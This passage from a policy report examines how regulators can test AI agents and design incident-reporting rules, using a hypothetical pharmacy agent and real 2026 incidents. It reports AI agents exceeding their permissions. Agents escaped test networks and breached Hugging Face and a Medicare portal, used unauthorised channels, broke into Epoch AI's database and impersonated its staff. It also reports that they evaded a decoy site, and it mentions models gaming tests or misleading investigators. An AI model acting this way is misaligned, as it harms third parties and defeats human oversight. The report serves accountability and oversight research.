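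Raw logs let an outsider find mistakes in how the company scored its tests. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 runs in which the agent gave a plausible answer without properly using its tools, including 17 with no tool call at all. A summary would have counted all 27 as reasonable results under faults. Large developers have too many logs for anyone to read. Anthropic still had 9.2 million transcripts left after a first scan for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A regulator could instead pick a few hundred logs at random and ask for them in full.

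A record of recovery times needs to include the slowest cases as well as the average. If a company stops all its agents within 15 minutes in each of 20 drills, the true rate at which it misses that deadline could still be about 14%.

An independent rerun of an AI test will rarely match the original word for word. The injector that Iannillo's team built logs every fault and chooses the same faults if the random seed and the agent's tool calls are the same. But the model's replies vary, so whole runs do too. A supplier and a regulator's laboratory should therefore compare failure rates. Suppose the supplier reports no failures in 300 runs and the laboratory finds three in 100. If the true rate were the same in both sets, the chance of all three failures falling in the laboratory's runs would be about 1.5%, so the regulator would have good reason to ask what differed between the two tests.

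For most systems, a regulator could reasonably ask for the fault list, every failed run, the recovery times and a retest after each significant change, with the logs available on request. Witnessed tests and reruns cost more, so the regulator could reserve them for systems that can kill people and for results that look suspicious.

### Secrecy, security, small firms and box-ticking

Companies worry about giving secrets to rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern about publication, but a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are direct competitors, yet all four took part in the same assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Cotra points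 out that when access is confidential, outsiders can't judge whether the evaluator did a good job. Publishing the fault list, the totals and a description of each redaction would partly address this problem.

A record of failed tests could also help an attacker, since it describes what breaks the system. The company can let inspectors read the sensitive parts on its premises, as Illinois allows for audits, and publish the rest after it has fixed the problem. This protects against leaks better than sending every detail to a government database, which attackers may break into. Logs from realistic tests may also contain patients' records. Replacing the names is fairly easy, but inventing all the data would make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

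Small firms may not be able to afford all this, although the computing costs less than one might expect. Iannillo's team ran open models on consumer Apple computers, and the final set of 1,350 runs took about 58 hours, plus 18 hours of automated scoring. The team has also published its injector. Staff time to design realistic faults and work out the right answers probably costs more. A shared library of tests for pharmacies would spread that cost. A regulator could ask a small supplier for 300 runs on its five most dangerous faults and reserve larger tests for suppliers with thousands of hospitals.

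Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. A fixed fault list makes this worse for AI, because a developer can train a model on the listed faults until it passes. The regulator can keep part of the list secret, change it every year, and let the witness choose a fault on the morning of the test. If the agent copes with a stock count that is exactly 24 hours old but misses one that is 31 hours old, the supplier has prepared it only for the test.

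## How reporting rules change what companies look for and disclose

A regulator can weigh only the test records companies create and the failures they disclose. Reporting rules affect both. A company that expects a report to bring fines or lawsuits has a reason not to write one, and may prefer not to look for failures at all.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with well-established reporting and classified the reporting systems in each by seven design choices drawn from the literature. The table shows, in simplified form, how those choices tend to vary with the goal.

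| Design choice | To learn from failures | To hold companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent the next failure | Correct or punish past harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
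| Enforcement | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
| Anonymity | Often confidential or anonymous | The regulator usually knows which company reported |
| What happens next | The receiver shares the lessons | The receiver audits, orders repairs or imposes fines |

A single system could in theory serve both goals, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the goals call for opposite designs. Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy agent's supplier realises that she set the stock count to expire after a day instead of a minute. If reports go to an office that can fine her employer, she may correct the setting without reporting it. If they go to an office with no such power, other suppliers may learn from her mistake, but nobody is held accountable for the patients who missed a dose. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

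Their study shows which designs exist but gives weaker evidence that they work, since it covers only American industries and includes no cost-benefit analysis. They cite some evidence that accountability changes behaviour. Kesari found in 2023 that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

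### Aviation's protected reports

The best-known system for learning from incident reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names before it shares anything with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but no other aircraft is nearby. If she reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years can't use it.

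By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year. According to Wei and Heim, it has revealed hazards that no other source did.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has proved difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and guard the technical details that others would need to learn anything from their reports. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

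The aviation system mainly protects individuals, so it may be a better model for AI companies' staff than for the companies. Under a similar system, the OpenAI team that saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May could have told a neutral body without waiting for its leaders to decide whether the matter was serious. This would require a law that overrides confidentiality agreements and a neutral body with enough expertise to understand the report.

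### Why a company might test less

A duty to report failures can make testing unprofitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pharmacy agent misses 1% of frozen stock counts and its supplier must report every miss it finds in testing. A batch of 300 test runs costs €6,000 and reveals three misses on average. Fixing the problem early saves the supplier €10,000 in later claims, but each report costs it €5,000 in legal advice and lost sales. If a batch reveals three misses, the supplier loses €11,000, whereas it would have gained €4,000 without the reporting duty.

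| | No duty to report | Duty to report | Duty with cheaper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from fixing the problem | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Cost of 300 tests | −€6,000 | −€6,000 | −€6,000 |
| Cost of three reports | €0 | −€15,000 | −€3,000 |
| **Net result of testing** | **€4,000** | **−€11,000** | **€1,000** |

A supplier that cared only about money would test if it had no duty to report, but would stop testing once a law required it to report. Patients would then be less safe than they were before the law.

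One remedy is to require the 300 tests as well. Arnold and Llerena similarly think that minimum requirements for risk assessments would remove the incentive to do less. But if inspectors catch only one in ten suppliers that skip the tests, the fine must exceed €110,000 to outweigh the €11,000 that skipping them saves. The law would also have to specify which kinds of fault to inject, because the supplier could otherwise test 300 timeouts, which AI agents usually handle well.

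Another remedy is to make each report cheaper. In the last column, a report costs €1,000 and testing is profitable again. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies aren't worse off for having looked for problems.

The number of tests also matters when a regulator compares companies. A rival supplier that ran only 30 tests of an equally unreliable agent would have a 74% chance of finding no misses. If the regulator counted only failures, the less careful company would look safer.

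The same incentive applies to searching logs. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes when an incident happens from when the company detects it and when it tells those affected. Most deadlines start at detection, so a company that seldom searches its logs can report an incident months after it happened without breaking the law. A legislator could instead start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have found the incident. The FAA does this for pilots, who have ten days to report a violation from when they knew or should have known of it.

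### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting rules in the EU and the American states:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.
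5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

#### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals what failed on one occasion.

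The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it could overwhelm the authority. By the same numbers, an authority that receives ten reports of harm a year could receive 3,000 more if near misses were included. Reviewing them at an hour each would occupy almost two full-time reviewers, which a state could afford. But AI agents can produce near misses much faster than hospitals do, and a vague definition would cover nearly anything. Under the federal guidance, for example, every badly configured sandbox might qualify.

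When a reporting duty is vague, companies can deny that it covers a problem. For example, when NHTSA's rules didn't make clear which documents about defects car manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

A workable rule would require companies to report promptly when an agent breaks a limit its operator set, even if nobody is hurt, and to report a quarterly total of lesser events. The authority should not fine a company for the near miss itself. Wei and Heim find broad agreement in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

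#### Tests and internal use

After the events of 2026, it is easy to argue that reporting rules should cover tests. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never went on sale, and developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

Developers could object that if every escape on an isolated network required a separate report, the company with the best tests would look the most dangerous and might switch to less demanding tests. The authority could avoid this by asking for immediate reports only when an agent affects outsiders or leaves the isolated network. For other escapes, the company could report the total and the number of test runs.

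Early reports don't have to be complete. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI could have sent a short first notice with little difficulty, and it later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

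Voluntary disclosure sometimes works well. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory and Epoch published accounts on the same day, although no law required them to. Epoch also proposed that evaluators get consent before testing on someone's systems, monitor the test and report fully afterwards.

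Neely compares this with shipping and electricity, where insurers paid for safety inspections long before governments wrote rules. But he attributes the openness largely to each side being certain that the other would publish. That pressure disappears when the people affected don't notice anything, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

#### Investigations and evidence

METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The obvious precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but can't regulate anyone. Airlines and manufacturers may take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information, and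 Wei and Heim think this access makes them more willing to cooperate. Claimants can't use the board's own accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though the investigators' factual reports are admissible.

Someone investigating an AI incident would need rare skills and access to trade secrets. Companies that take part could also steer the findings towards a cause that suits them. Investigating only the most serious incidents would limit how often those skills and that access are needed. The authority could reduce the companies' influence by choosing the investigator and the period to examine, and by settling disputes over redactions itself.

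Investigators also need evidence, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the American state laws don't specify what developers must preserve. Once reporting is compulsory, companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately record less, so a reporting duty without a record-keeping duty could leave investigators with less evidence than before.

Keeping all logs indefinitely would be expensive and would expose private data, so the law has to set a retention period. Six months, the AI Act's minimum for logs from high-risk systems, is probably too short, because Anthropic discovered one of its January incidents in August, about seven months later. Two years would have covered every discovery delay that became public in 2026. Developers could keep full logs for tests with internet access or disabled safeguards, and summaries for routine tests.

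Tracing an agent to its source is harder. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. Developers could make their agents identify themselves to websites, but an agent that escapes its limits may also stop identifying itself. OpenAI's agents used 3,700 names on the German wiki. Records that the model's provider keeps where the agent can't reach them would be more reliable, but the victim would have to know which provider to ask.

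AI developers can start sharing lessons without a new law, and several, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the aim as getting timely, actionable information to the right people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear, so a regulator can't assume from the agreement alone that a lesson has reached rival companies.

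### What a safe harbour should protect

A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but fear of lawsuits is clearly common.

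The main danger is that a safe harbour protects negligence. Suppose the pharmacy supplier has known for three months that its tool returns old stock counts and has done nothing. A patient falls ill, and the supplier files a report the next day and claims protection. The result depends on what the law protects:

| What the law protects | What the patient can do | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
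| The report, which nobody may use as evidence | Sue, using the logs and witnesses | Fine the supplier, if it has other evidence |
| The supplier, from fines | Sue | Order repairs |
| The supplier, from all liability | Nothing | At most, order repairs |

Making a report inadmissible in court would remove much of the fear of writing candidly while still allowing an injured patient to be compensated. This protection is imperfect because a lawyer can still use the report to work out where to look for evidence, so the authority would also have to keep it confidential. Exclusions like those in aviation could deny protection to a supplier that knowingly left a fault in place.

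IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports liability protections under a regulatory regime. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. A deposit rewards reporting without reducing victims' rights, but a company that doesn't look for problems, and so has none to report, might appear to be taking part in good faith.

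The US government is moving towards a safe harbour for cybersecurity reporting. On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026) reports that the task force then recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

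News outlets disagree about whom this would help. Newsroom America describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, whereas LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry them out. The difference is large because a developer that reports a break-in by its own agents may have caused it through carelessness, unlike a hospital that reports being the victim of one.

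A presidential memo in December goes further by giving federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and ease companies' liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the memo covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for repairs and prevention. On that description, a developer might be able to use the memo after a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The visa applications and the false police tip would fit it less well, because they weren't really cyber threats.

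This approach is also in tension with GovAI's. If only voluntary reports are protected, each new reporting duty reduces the number of reports that qualify. A state that required companies to report near misses would need to protect those reports in the same law.

### Reporting beyond frontier models

Most of the reporting rules written after the summer's incidents concern a few large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow. They criticise New York's RAISE Act for relying on a computing threshold and would look instead at how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

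Two developments support their case. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many for browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Developers of open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, will find it hard to report incidents. Suppose the pharmacy agent runs on such a model on the hospital's servers. The model's developer never sees the agent's work, the supplier may see only error logs, and the hospital sees the empty shelf. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Consumers already tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll, 81% of people who had a problem with a product reported it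 to the seller or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency.

Extending the duty to every hospital and software company would be costly, and "autonomy" is much harder to measure than computing power. Small firms might spend more on deciding whether the duty covers them than on writing reports. Matias and Zhang partly answer this by calling for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. For example, a hospital could send one short form to its supplier, and the supplier could pass on only the cases that involve harm or a fault other customers may share.

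They also want standards for analysing incidents and warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. An investigator who asks the pharmacy agent why it placed no order should therefore check its answer against the logs.

### Public databases and a common form

Anyone can already submit AI incidents to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. But these collections rely mainly on news and other public reports, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has the same limit because it scans the web for media reports. All of these sources will therefore include a driverless car that kills someone but miss an empty shelf that a pharmacist spots and phones a supplier about.

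The databases are useful for finding new kinds of harm, and they don't depend on companies to report their own failures. But like bug reports, they can't show how often AI systems fail. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. The entries also often lack the technical details needed to prevent a repeat. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

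Combining reports from several sources captures more incidents. One study estimated that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Dixon and Frase similarly recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports for AI.

Such a mixture works only if the reports are compatible. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to prevent the same problem for AI. Its criteria include what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, and which system and task were involved.

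If the hospital and the supplier both described the missed medicine order in this format, an analyst could recognise that the two reports describe the same event and compare it with similar failures in other countries. But each country decides who has to report, and most of the criteria are optional, so the hospital could fill in every compulsory field without mentioning that the stock count was a day old.
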